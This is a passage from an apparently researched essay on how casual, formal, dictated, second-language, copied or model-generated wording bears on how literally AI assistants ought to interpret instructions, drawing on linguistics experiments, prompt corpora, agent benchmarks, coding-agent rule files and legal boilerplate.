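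Style and exactness probably do go together in practice, since both take effort. But a follower can see how exact an instruction is by reading it, and doesn't need to guess from the punctuation. What matters is how much style adds once the follower has taken the content into account. That means comparing writers who ask for the same thing in the same detail:

$$\frac{P(\text{style}\mid L,\text{content})}{P(\text{style}\mid F,\text{content})}$$

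Suppose everyone in a group asks to have only the tmp folder deleted, and those who would be furious about any other deletion write "pls" as often as those who wouldn't mind. In this group, "pls" is no evidence of how literally someone meant the request, even if casual messages are much vaguer than formal ones on average.

### Two reasons for leaving details out

Style could still matter for whatever the instruction leaves open, and casual messages often leave a lot open. Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "can u get lunch for friday". The manager may not care what the lunch is, or may care a great deal but assume the assistant remembers Tuesday's conversation, when they agreed on a £60 budget and discussed a guest who can't eat gluten.

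The assistant has to fill in the same gaps in both cases, but is free to choose only if the manager doesn't care. If the manager is relying on Tuesday's conversation, few lunches are acceptable, and the assistant has to work out which. So a brief, casual message can come from someone with exact wishes. It may even be brief because both people know those wishes so well that spelling them out would seem odd.

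The proposal treats casual wording as an invitation to infer what the writer wants. That is reasonable for both managers, but the assistant still has to work out what the manager wants rather than do what the assistant thinks best. Otherwise, the assistant might order a nice lunch that the guest can't eat.

Looking for the missing details first is fairly safe, because a manager who doesn't care about the lunch won't mind getting the one discussed on Tuesday. If the assistant finds nothing, the manager may have no preference, or may have forgotten that a different assistant was there on Tuesday. An AI system starting a new conversation is often like the assistant who missed Tuesday's discussion, so it has less reason than a close colleague to assume that a missing detail is its to choose.

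### What precision suggests about a speaker

Most of the human evidence on style and precision concerns the impressions people form of each other. Beltrama (2018), in *Precision and speaker qualities*, found that people who used precise numbers seemed more articulate, intelligent and educated to listeners than people who used round ones, but also more annoying, pedantic and uptight.

That comparison leaves out speakers who make clear they are approximating, so Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, compared "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" and "about fifty minutes". Participants read short scenes in which a speaker used one of these forms, then rated that speaker on ten seven-point scales. The researchers recruited 216 people and excluded 61 who failed a comprehension check.

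Speakers who used precise numbers scored higher than those who said "about" on scales for competence (5.01 against 4.84) and for seeming pedantic and uptight (4.37 against 4.10), and lower on scales for warmth (4.37 against 4.58). Those who used plain round numbers scored in between on all three. The only reliable difference between precise and plain round numbers was in how pedantic and uptight the speaker seemed.

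These differences are small, at most about a quarter of a point on scales where individual ratings typically varied by about a point. They also depended on the setting. When testifying in court, speakers were rated more competent if they said "forty-nine" than if they said "about fifty" (5.13 against 4.74). When the speaker was getting to know new colleagues, the advantage disappeared (4.93 against 4.95). In a second experiment, where each participant saw a single illustrated conversation, precise speakers were again rated more competent than approximate ones (5.16 against 4.90).

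Beltrama and colleagues point out that people sometimes use words such as "about" to be polite. A manager who needs exactly forty-nine chairs may write "about fifty chairs would be great" to avoid seeming fussy. A softened number can therefore reflect tact instead of a wish to give latitude, especially between people who want to be liked. If people worry less about seeming fussy to a machine, "about fifty" may be better evidence of latitude in a request to an AI system than in one to a colleague.

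People also adjust their precision to the listener's needs, even in a friendly exchange. Beltrama and colleagues cite an experiment in which strangers who were asked for the time rounded it less often if the other person seemed to need an exact answer, for example to set a watch.

### Nerdy and chill speakers

If precise speech makes a person seem uptight, listeners might also expect an uptight person to speak precisely. *(Im)precise personae* (Beltrama and Schwarz, 2024) tested this with cartoon characters. Arthur and Rachel look serious and wear glasses and clothes like school uniforms. Alex and Eva smile, slouch and wear casual clothes. Descriptions from a separate group of 240 people confirmed that Arthur came across as nerdy and Alex as laid-back, or "chill".

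In each scene, one character asks a question and the other looks at a phone and answers with a round number, such as "$200". The participant then sees two phones, one face up and the other face down, and decides which one the speaker was looking at. If the face-up phone shows $207, a participant who thinks that "$200" could describe $207 will choose it, while a participant who interprets "$200" strictly will choose the face-down phone. The proportion of face-down choices therefore measures how strictly people interpret the number.

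The visible number differed from the spoken one by 5–18% of the main counting unit, not of the spoken number. For prices that unit was 100, so the phone would show a price between $5 and $18 away from $200. In other scenes the numbers matched exactly or were far apart, and almost everyone chose the phone the researchers expected.

Among 306 participants, the estimated probability of a strict reading was 49% for the nerdy speaker and 29% for the chill one. Older participants and those who saw a larger gap between the numbers were stricter in general, but neither factor changed the effect of the character. The difference between the characters was large among participants who thought they had little in common with the speaker they saw, and it disappeared among those who thought they had a lot in common.

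Cartoons can't show whether nerdy speakers make people stricter or chill speakers make them more lenient. To find out, Beltrama and Schwarz (2024) added a group that was told nothing about the speakers' personalities in *Social stereotypes affect imprecision resolution across different tasks*. The other groups read that the speakers were either nerdy (studious, introverted and uptight) or chill (extroverted, sociable and laid-back). In the covered-screen task, participants were stricter with nerdy speakers than with undescribed ones, and more lenient with chill speakers.

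The second experiment used the same dialogues but showed only one phone, with its number visible. Participants knew that the speaker was looking at this phone and had to judge whether the answer was right or wrong. They accepted imprecise answers more often from chill speakers than from speakers with no description, but they treated nerdy speakers no differently from those with no description.

None of the hypotheses predicted this asymmetry. Beltrama and Schwarz suggest that calling an answer "wrong" criticises the speaker, and that participants may have hesitated to criticise someone who seemed to care about accuracy. But they also point out that if participants generally avoided blaming speakers, participants should have accepted more imprecise answers in this task than in the covered-screen task, and they didn't.

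The speaker's gender made no difference in either experiment, although in other settings it affects how much people believe a speaker. The personality descriptions may have been prominent enough to hide any effect of gender.

Like the marbles experiment about reasonable descriptions, the right-or-wrong task is the closer of the two to following an instruction. Only the relaxed personality affected its results. If the same holds for instructions, followers would be more lenient than usual with a writer they consider easy-going, but considering a writer fussy would not make them stricter.

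### From the person to the sentence

In all their experiments, Beltrama and Schwarz varied the drawing or description of the speaker but kept the answer as "$200". They found that beliefs about a speaker affect how strictly people interpret a number, but they didn't test whether people interpret "its 200 lol" more leniently than "It is $200."

Casual style would have only a small effect on how strictly people interpret numbers, even if it makes the writer seem easy-going and people interpret numbers from easy-going writers loosely, because each step weakens the effect. Suppose a casual message raises the probability that its writer is easy-going from 50% to 70% (invented figures), and that readers interpret numbers strictly at the rates found in the cartoon experiment. Strict readings would then fall only from 39% to 35%. A follower who already knows the writer would learn even less, since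 one lower-case message hardly changes an opinion formed over years.

The participants may also have been wrong. They expected nerdy speakers to be exact, but nobody checked whether real people with those personalities mean their numbers more exactly. An easy-going person can have a strict budget, for example. To find out, researchers would have to collect instructions in both styles, ask the writers what results they would have accepted, and compare the answers.

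### How people write to chatbots

Casual wording may also be losing whatever value it had as evidence, because people are changing how they write to AI systems. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

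| Feature | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests, as a share of all requests and questions | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Fragments and pasted material, as a share of indirect requests | 23.8% | 40.0% |
| Requests for a task that name the action | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, counting only the first message of a conversation | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Politeness markers, as a share of all requests and questions | 16.2% | 10.9% |

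An indirect request conveys what the user wants without a command or an ordinary question, as in "I need this song translated". Polite requests such as "Can you translate this song?" also count as indirect, but these became much rarer. Indirect requests grew more common because users wrote more fragments such as "translate song" and pasted in more text without any instruction.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now trust the system to infer what they leave out. In one of their examples, a user who might once have written "translate this to English" now writes "to English". The shorter wording is more casual but gives the system no more latitude, since the user wants the same translation. The trend toward shorter prompts is therefore better evidence that people rely on context than that they have stopped caring about details.

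A few prompts combined a loose question with a strict format, for example "Does measurement require two? Limit your answer to yes or no". There were seven of these in 2023 and eleven in 2025, too few to show a trend.

Some of the change may come from new users rather than new habits, because many more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023. People may also share conversations that are unusually successful or funny. The researchers didn't measure how often independent annotators agreed, and naming an action is hard to distinguish from implying it. They use the prompt "All the code needed for my project transcendence cybernetic ascension" in one place as an example of a request with explicit content and in another as an example of a request with implicit content.

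Technical users seem to be moving the other way. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a small sample of prompts associated with a Reddit community where people discuss prompting techniques. They suggest that two registers may be developing, one short and dependent on context and the other long and explicit. If so, a prompt's style may reflect the user's habits more than how much latitude the particular request gives.

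### If everyone writes casually

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a cue when it becomes the norm. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that one user in five wants strict scope. At first, 40% of those users write casually, compared with 80% of the users who would welcome some initiative. Casual style has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so seeing it lowers the probability of strict scope from 20% to 11%.

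If casual style spreads until 85% of the strict users and 95% of the others write that way, the ratio rises to about 0.89, and a casual message lowers the probability that the user is strict only to 18%. A system that had learned from older messages to treat casual users as easy-going would then be wrong about many of them.

Formal style can become rarer without becoming less informative. In this example, 60% of the strict users and 20% of the others write formally at first, and 15% and 5% do so later. The ratio is 3 in both periods, so a formal message raises the probability of strict scope from 20% to 43%. But if most of the users who still write formally are people who write everything that way, such as lawyers or retired teachers, the ratio will be close to 1 for formal style too.

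A change in one person's style avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on how that person compares with everyone else. If a user has sent lower-case fragments all afternoon and then writes two complete sentences about the customer database, the change may well be a sign that they mean those sentences more literally, though it could also come from switching from a phone to a laptop.

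Explicit restrictions are less sensitive to fashion. The word "ONLY" in the request about the tmp folder means that nothing else should be deleted, and it will still mean that however many people write "pls".

### What AI systems do when only the style changes

Chen and colleagues varied the style of requests to AI email assistants while keeping their content the same, the kind of experiment that is missing for human listeners. A language model rewrote the requests to be direct or indirect, formal or casual, concise or verbose, among other variations. It had to keep names, numbers and dates the same, and a second model checked that each version still asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the rewrites by hand and agreed completely on whether each one kept the original intent.

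They tested the rewrites on three sets of tasks. In EnronQA, the system answers questions about a collection of emails. In ToolTalk and WorkBench, it uses software tools to do office work, such as sending or deleting messages. The table shows the success rate of gpt-5.6-terra, the most thoroughly tested model, with the original wording, and the change in percentage points for each style. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

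| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |

Casual wording had no significant effect on any of the tasks. This is mild evidence that the model didn't treat casual style as permission to do more. WorkBench counts a task as successful only if the mailbox and other records end up exactly as they should, so an agent that made extra changes in response to casual requests would have failed more often. But the tasks may have offered few opportunities to do more than was asked, and Chen and colleagues weren't trying to measure initiative.

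With formal wording, the agents left out actions that the user had requested. This doesn't support the proposal, because an agent that took instructions literally would leave out only actions that the user hadn't requested. In WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly the whole drop in success. In ToolTalk, the share of required actions that the agents carried out fell by about 10 percentage points, while the rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly.

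Formal wording may have made agents somewhat more careful in the WorkBench tasks they attempted. Unwanted changes fell from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%. Agents can't make unwanted changes in tasks where they do nothing, but if those tasks were typical, inaction alone would have lowered the figure only to about 7.8%. With 90 tasks, however, the difference could easily be noise.

A more ordinary explanation is grammatical. In "I would appreciate it if you could delete the message", the main verb is "appreciate" and the requested action comes in a subordinate clause. Chen and colleagues found that formal rewrites usually kept the verb that named the action but often moved it into such a clause, while indirect rewrites often dropped it. The agents also did worst with these two styles. On this view, they did worse because the request was harder to recognise as a request, and the formal style was incidental.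 "Delete the message from Carlos." is a complete sentence with standard punctuation and no slang, so it is formal by their definition, but it might have caused no trouble.

The effect also varied between models. Formal wording reduced success on ToolTalk by 16.7 points for gpt-5.4-mini but by a non-significant 3.5 points for Kimi-K2.6. Indirect wording was more consistently harmful. Yet users seem to be writing more indirectly, according to Šekrst and Karlić, because they believe AI systems will understand.

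### Speaking instead of typing

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found nearly the reverse for casual and formal speech. They used a language model to rephrase written arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice problems as if someone had spoken them, either in conversation or as a prepared talk, and gave the new versions to five small open models. Conversational wording lowered accuracy by 7.4% relative to the original, and the more formal spoken wording lowered it by 4.1%.

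The two studies are compatible, because a task agent and a small model solving arithmetic problems can fail for different reasons. Together they count against any simple rule that AI systems handle one register better. Hu and colleagues argue that a change does harm when it destroys parts of the original text, and that adding new words around those parts does much less harm. Accuracy fell most where little of the original wording survived.

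Typing generally lowered accuracy less than speech did, though the gap vanished on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to select an answer. The most visible signs of casual typing did fairly little harm. Keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 3.0% on average, and accuracy hardly changed until about one word in eight contained an error. Removing capital letters and punctuation lowered it by 2.7%.

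Hu and colleagues also tested the kind of rewriting that some dictation tools do before passing on a spoken request. Deleting hesitations such as "um" from the conversational version didn't help. Tightening the wording lowered accuracy by 7–8%, about as much as the unedited conversational version did. Compressing the request into concise, textbook-like prose lowered accuracy by 24.1%, or by 14.9% when they counted only the problems that a judge model considered unchanged in meaning.

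Style is weaker evidence of how literally an instruction was meant when the user may not have chosen it. Suppose someone says, "um, can you clear out the, no wait, just the tmp folder, leave the rest", and a dictation tool sends "Please clear the tmp folder." The tool's version is more formal, but it drops the only explicit restriction. A follower who inferred a strict scope from the formal wording would be right by luck. The user's own words, though messier, would have been much better evidence.

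### Second-language writers

Style is evidence of what a writer wants only if the writer could have chosen a different style. Someone who writes "delete file from folder" may be a native speaker using shorthand, or may have a first language without articles. A reader who takes the sentence as casual will misjudge the second writer, who may have worked hard on it.

Formality can also mislead a reader about how literally an instruction was meant. Šekrst and Karlić point out that Japanese and Korean build levels of politeness and formality into their grammar, so speakers have to signal a level even in a routine request. Someone used to that may carry some of the formality over into English without wanting to be read more literally.

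Experiments with listeners suggest that people do make allowances. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, describe a listener who assumes that mistakes can creep in between what a speaker intends and what the listener hears:

$$P(s_i\mid s_p)\propto P(s_i)\times P(s_i\rightarrow s_p)$$

Here $s_p$ is the sentence the listener perceives and $s_i$ is a sentence the speaker might have intended. The first factor on the right is how likely anyone is to intend $s_i$, and the last is how likely $s_i$ is to come out as $s_p$. If listeners expect more errors from people with foreign accents, they should more readily replace an implausible sentence from such a speaker with a plausible one.

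In three experiments, Gibson and colleagues found that native English speakers were more likely to interpret implausible sentences as their sensible counterparts when the speaker had a foreign accent. One test sentence was "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which strictly means that the candle received the daughter, and its sensible counterpart was "gave the candle to the daughter". FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2026 replication that extended the finding to speakers with language disorders.

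The same reasoning applies to an instruction such as "substitute the old logo for the new one". Strictly, this means putting the old logo back. Suppose that only 2% of people who write about replacing a logo want the old one back. If native speakers mix up the two logos in this phrase 1% of the time, the probability that a native speaker who writes this wants the new logo is about 33%. If second-language writers mix them up 10% of the time, the probability for them is about 84%. These figures are invented, and the native rate may be too low. Only the expected error rate differs between the two cases, and it changes which reading is more likely.

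As with the 4,870-word abstract, this repairs the instruction and doesn't give the follower more freedom. Someone who has worked out that a writer wants the new logo still has no reason to change the colour scheme.

Listeners are more generous with second-language speakers in some cases but not in others. *Chinese comprehenders' interpretation of underinformativeness in L1 and L2 accented speech narratives* reports that Chinese participants were more tolerant of missing information when the speaker had a foreign accent. But *The impact of foreign accent on irony interpretation* reports that Spanish listeners found ironic praise, a compliment phrased as something rude, less ironic from foreign speakers than from native ones. In an experiment by Puhacheuskaya (2025), readers found sentences less sensible when they believed the writer was an immigrant with a strong accent.

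The results on missing information and irony could both arise because people assume that second-language speakers have less control over their wording. Listeners would then treat an omission as less deliberate and be slower to look for a hidden meaning in an odd remark. If so, someone reading a second-language writer's instructions would have reason to infer less from what the writer left out or how formal the message sounds, and to rely more on what the writer plainly asked for. They would also need to be careful not to mistake unfamiliar wording for nonsense, as Puhacheuskaya's readers may have done.

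### Dialect

A dialect has its own grammatical rules, so features that look like careless English to an outsider may be regular. Chen and colleagues also tested dialects, using a program to rewrite requests with features of Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. All four versions lowered gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy on EnronQA, by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The Singaporean version also significantly reduced success on both sets of agent tasks, by 8.7 points on ToolTalk and 7.0 on WorkBench. The Indian version reduced success on ToolTalk by 14.7 points.

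These figures probably exaggerate the problem for real users, because the program applied as many dialect features as it could, and few people write that way. The failures were also in understanding the text, rather than in judging how literally to take an instruction. But casual wording didn't significantly harm the same model's performance on the same tasks, so the model wasn't simply treating dialect as casual English.

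A system that used writing style to decide how loosely to interpret instructions would further disadvantage people whose English differs from the standard. If it mistook unfamiliar grammar for casualness, a Singaporean user who asked it to delete one folder would be more likely to lose others than a user who made the same request in standard English.

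## Precise wording that was copied or generated

Many instructions contain wording that the sender copied from somewhere or had a language model write. Such an instruction can be full of exact figures, exclusions and technical terms that the sender never chose and may not have read. Exact wording usually takes effort, so the proposal treats it as evidence that the sender meant the instruction literally, but copying or generating text takes almost no effort.

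### Why the effort matters

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply the idea to written job applications. In their model, abler workers find it easier to put effort into an application, so on average they send better ones, and employers can learn something about ability from the text. If everyone could produce a good application without effort, employers would learn nothing from it. A signal is informative only if it is easier to send for the people who mean it, or at least easier relative to what they gain.

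People who write instructions usually differ in how much they gain from precise wording. Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to work out which files an assistant may change. Suppose also that listing them saves twenty minutes of undoing unwanted changes for a programmer who wants only those files changed, but two minutes for one who would welcome most of the other changes. Only the first programmer will bother, so the list is good evidence that the limit is meant strictly. If a project template already contains a suitable list and pasting it takes ten seconds, both programmers will paste it, and the assistant can't tell which kind it is working for.

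### How borrowing dilutes a cue

Some more invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Among people who write in their own words, suppose that 60% of those who want literal execution use precise phrasing, compared with 20% of those who want to give latitude. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Suppose also that half of all borrowed text is precise, whatever the sender wants, so that its ratio is 1. If a share $q$ of both kinds of writer borrow their wording, the ratio for precise phrasing overall is

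$$\frac{0.6(1-q)+0.5q}{0.2(1-q)+0.5q}$$

The table shows the results if one sender in five wants literal execution, as in the earlier examples.

| Writers who borrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a literal wish, given precise phrasing | Precise messages that are borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 43% | 0% |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 34% | 37% |
| Half | 1.6 | 28% | 64% |
| Nine in ten | 1.1 | 21% | 94% |

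The ratio falls fastest with the first writers who borrow their wording, and it has lost nearly half of its excess over 1 by the time a quarter of writers do. Borrowed text is more common among precise messages than among messages in general, because in this example only 28% of people who write their own messages write precisely.

The loss comes from mixing the two kinds of message. A follower who could tell which messages were borrowed could still use the ratio of 3 for the others. The example also assumes that people who want literal execution borrow no more often than anyone else, which isn't always true.

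### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert measured a loss of this kind on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for small contracts and send a short written proposal with each bid. They compared applications for coding jobs from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with applications from late March to July 2024. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. A proposal almost identical to another from the same worker got no credit for fit.

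Before ChatGPT, proposals that workers spent longer on got higher scores, even among proposals by the same person. Among workers who won a contract, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known that the proposals were informative, since raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67.

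By 2024 that figure had fallen to $14.85, and the scores no longer predicted who would complete the job well. The time workers spent on their proposals still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer reliably infer it from the text. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool had an average score of 11.88, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI tool's proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower.

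Proposal scores varied more in 2024 than before, so an employer could still distinguish a detailed proposal from a generic one, but had less reason to care about the difference. Galdin and Silbert also simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals, and estimate that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often. That scenario is more extreme than what they observed.

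Applicants have a reason to seem more capable than they are, but someone giving an instruction gains little by seeming strict if they would be happy with some initiative. People who borrow the wording of an instruction are therefore more likely to be saving time than trying to mislead anyone. In both cases, the follower loses the same information about how literally the instruction was meant.

Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued signs that a worker had read and understood the job, but found no clear evidence that they valued general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. If the same holds for instructions, details specific to the task are better evidence of how literally an instruction was meant than general polish is, provided that the sender supplied those details.

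### Students who paste their assignments

In *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) studied 33 programming learners aged 10 to 17 who used a code generator based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. The learners copied 864 of their 1,666 prompts (52%) from the task description, 233 of those only in part. Another 335 prompts were accurate rewordings, and 223 were vague or left out details.

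Codex produced good code for 81% of the prompts that learners copied, compared with 72% of the reworded prompts and 46% of the less detailed ones. Weaker learners may have written more of the less detailed prompts, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But a learner who saw these results would have a good reason to paste precise text regardless of how strictly they wanted Codex to follow it.

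Students still paste assignments into newer systems. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) covers 662 prompts from 146 conversations. Students pasted or uploaded the whole assignment in 14.0% of the prompts and included selected steps in 9.1%. These shares are lower than in the Codex study partly because follow-up messages count as prompts. If no student gave the model the whole assignment twice, nearly two-thirds of the conversations included it.

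The precise wording of a pasted assignment comes from the teacher. A student who needs full marks and one who only wants to see what such a program might look like can paste identical text. Most students with graded work probably want the requirements met, so an assistant should usually take them seriously. As with the 500-word limit on an application form, this inference rests on the user's situation rather than on the precise wording.

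Even for a student who wants full marks, following the pasted text literally may not be enough, because the teacher wrote it for someone taking the course. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) describes an introductory course at the University of Hamburg where solutions had to follow coding conventions that the individual questions didn't mention. If a student used more advanced concepts and couldn't explain them, tutors treated the work as probable plagiarism. An assistant that saw only the question could meet every stated requirement and still produce a solution that the tutors would reject. In Rahe and Maalej's experiment, 23 of the 37 students used the chatbot, and most of those eventually asked it for a full solution. In the Codex study, 11 of the copied prompts produced code that went beyond what the learners had been taught.

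Students may also want less than the pasted text describes. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories* found that students who pasted whole assignments often asked for a complete solution, while those who paraphrased the assignment more often wanted help with one part. An assignment that begins "Write a program that..." is a teacher's instruction to the student. When the student pastes it above the question "why does my loop never stop?", it is only background, and an assistant that wrote the program would be doing the student's homework unasked.

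### Rule files and shared templates

Programmers who use AI coding agents often give them standing instructions in a rule file, which the agent reads before it starts work. These files are often named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or, for the code editor Cursor, .cursorrules. The instructions can look very precise. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a .cursorrules example with instructions to avoid classes, a way of organising code, and to name files in "PascalCase", with a capital at the start of each word.

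Much of this text is copied. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) examined Cursor rules from 401 open-source projects and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. The average was 16.3% when projects whose rules were complete copies were excluded, but in each of the ten projects with the most copying, over 96% of the lines were duplicates. Developers took rules from similar projects, the documentation of software they used, and public collections of templates such as "awesome-cursorrules". Exact matching misses copied rules that someone reworded, but it may also count short lines that two people wrote independently.

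Instructions about how the model should behave were more likely to be duplicates than information about the project. So a line in a rule file telling an agent to give minimal answers is probably weaker evidence of what the developer wants than a line explaining what a project folder is for.

Copied emphasis is especially hard to interpret. The Papermark project's developers copied the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from Trigger.dev, whose software they use. Trigger.dev chose the capitals, so they are weak evidence of how strongly Papermark's developers feel. The developers probably want an agent to obey the line, because code written for another version might not work. Another project's developers copied "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication", but an agent could make an exception to that line without obviously breaking anything.

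Of the 12,110 .cursorrules files that Sun and colleagues collected, 67.3% never changed after they were created. Developers may paste in a template and forget about it, but most of the projects were also small (62.5% had 50 or fewer commits), and many may have ended before anyone needed to change the rules.

An agent may also have written the rules itself. Many coding agents have a built-in command that examines a project and generates a rule file, as Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. If the developer saves the file without reading it, the agent will later read its own guesses about the project as instructions.

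Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on real programming tasks and found that they followed the instructions in rule files well. Generated files didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but they made the tasks 20–23% more expensive on average, partly because the agents did more testing and exploring. Agents solved significantly more tasks with developers' own files than with generated ones. This fits the idea that developers' files contain something useful that an agent couldn't supply, but the researchers only measured whether the solutions worked, not whether they were what the developers wanted. The gain from developers' files over no file was only 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance.

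An agent may not be allowed to ignore a rule just because it looks copied. *PEEK* (2026) reprints instructions that require a coding agent to obey any AGENTS.md file that covers a file it changes, but direct instructions from the user take precedence. That order makes sense because a direct request is more likely to be in the user's own words, but it helps only when the two conflict. For example, if a copied rule requires a new test with every change and the user asks for a small correction, the agent can follow both by adding a test, even though nobody wanted one.

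### Specifications written by a model

A user can also ask a model to turn a vague idea into precise instructions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a specification for an app that reminds them to water their plants. The chatbot produces twenty numbered requirements, including a reminder at 8:00 and a maximum of 50 plants, and the user pastes them into a coding assistant. If the user had written the limit of 50, it would presumably have had some purpose. But the chatbot may have included it only because specifications often contain limits, and the user may own 60 plants.

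Many of the developers' original descriptions were too vague to test an agent on, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write new ones for their experiment. These averaged 212 words and were never shorter than 96. The researchers checked them all and judged them specific enough for an agent to solve the tasks. But the model had access to the code that the developers eventually wrote. When a model expands a request before the work has started, any detail the user didn't mention is a guess.

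It is hard to tell how many instructions come from a model. Jiang and Nam say a small proportion of rule files appear to be model-written, judging by leftover remarks such as "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern". The true proportion is probably higher, because users can delete these remarks.

### Experts borrow too

Laypeople seem to borrow precise wording. Peggy Karkeet, whose will left a California court unsure what she meant by "executrix", also wrote that her friend could act "without bond or order of Court", a phrase she had probably seen in a legal document. Lawyers also use precise wording that they didn't choose and can't explain, so someone following an instruction can't trust its precise wording just because an expert wrote it.

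Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) is about a clause in government bonds that usually ranks the debt *pari passu*, or in equal step, with similar debt. In 2000 a creditor won a case in Belgium with an interpretation of the clause that most specialists considered wrong. Many lawyers who draft standard contracts kept using the old wording after the decision, even though changing it might have protected their clients from further cases.

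When Gulati and Scott interviewed lawyers about the clause, most could not coherently explain its origin, purpose or meaning, according to a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell. Adams (2014) adds in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* that no surviving evidence from the time shows what the clause was originally for. *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the opening chapter of Gulati and Scott's book, quotes a lawyer whose firm had paid for a computer program for these deals. A junior lawyer entered details such as the type of bond and which side the firm represented, and had a standard contract in three and a half minutes.

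These lawyers were experts in the field and could have drafted a precise clause themselves, so their skill does not guarantee that they chose this one. The same doubt applies to the courts' presumption that a lawyer who drafts a will uses technical words in their technical sense. The presumption is reasonable for a phrase the lawyer picked for this client, but less reasonable for one from the firm's standard form.

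Lawyers may still have kept the clause deliberately. A lawyer might want it in the contract without having any view on what it requires, because investors could become suspicious if a familiar clause disappeared. Lawyers may also have more control than they admit. Another Jotwell review, of a later article by Gulati, Scott and Mark Weidemaier, compares lawyers to people who claim to drift with the current but paddle when nobody is looking.

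### Borrowing on purpose

Defenders of the proposal can answer that copying a text is sometimes the best way to ask for it to be followed literally. Suppose a small exporter pastes in a customs authority's specification for electronic records and asks an assistant to convert her sales data to match it. She may not understand half of the terms, but she wants the assistant to follow every line because the authority's software will reject anything else. She is in the same position as the homeowner who ordered elm saplings.

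If this is common, copying can itself be evidence that the sender wants the instruction followed literally. The dilution example assumed that strict and easy-going senders copy equally often. Suppose instead that 80% of people who want literal execution paste in an official text, and 20% of people who would accept something similar do too (these figures are also invented). Pasting then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a literal reading, even if the wording itself adds no evidence.

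Adopting someone else's text affects the three demands of literal execution differently. It gives the assistant a strong reason to read terms strictly as the customs authority defines them. It also makes repairs riskier. If the specification has a column named "recieved_date", the assistant should keep the misspelling, because the authority's software may look for that exact name. In a message the exporter wrote herself, the same misspelling would usually be a slip. But the specification does little to settle scope, such as whether the assistant may correct the spelling of a customer's address while converting the data.

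People can also adopt a document without intending every line. A landlord who downloads a standard lease may want the tenant to follow it closely but may never have noticed the clause about cleaning the swimming pool. If the house has no pool, nobody will be confused. A clause that bans bicycles from the hallway is harder to interpret, because the tenant can't tell whether the landlord cares about it.

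### Telling adoption from ignorance

Several signs suggest that a sender knows what is in a borrowed text and wants the follower to stick to it:

- The sender gives the source and a reason for using it, as in "this is the journal's checklist, and they send back anything that doesn't match".
- A teacher, a regulator or a piece of software will check the result against the text.
- The sender has adapted it, for example by filling in blanks or crossing out clauses that don't apply. An empty "[PROJECT NAME]" or a chatbot's opening remark suggests that nobody read it closely.
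- Someone added the rule on its own, especially after a mistake. A line that a developer added to a rule file the day after an agent deleted the wrong folder is much better evidence than one that arrived with two hundred others.
- The sender refers to details of the text later, or objects when the follower departs from them.
- The text is consistent with what the sender has asked for elsewhere. If a rule file requires a tool that the project doesn't use, the developer probably copied it without much thought.

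The lack of such signs is weaker evidence. Only about a third of the .cursorrules files that Sun and colleagues studied changed after creation, but a developer may have left a template unedited because they read it carefully and agreed with all of it.

Some of the signs also work better for copied text than for generated text. A template written for a different project often fits badly, so a good fit suggests that somebody chose or adapted it with care. But a model that has read the project can produce rules that fit well and have no unfilled blanks, even if the developer never reads them. The AI-written proposals on Freelancer.com scored well on fit for the same reason. An outside check or a later objection from the sender is still informative, because neither depends on how the text was written.

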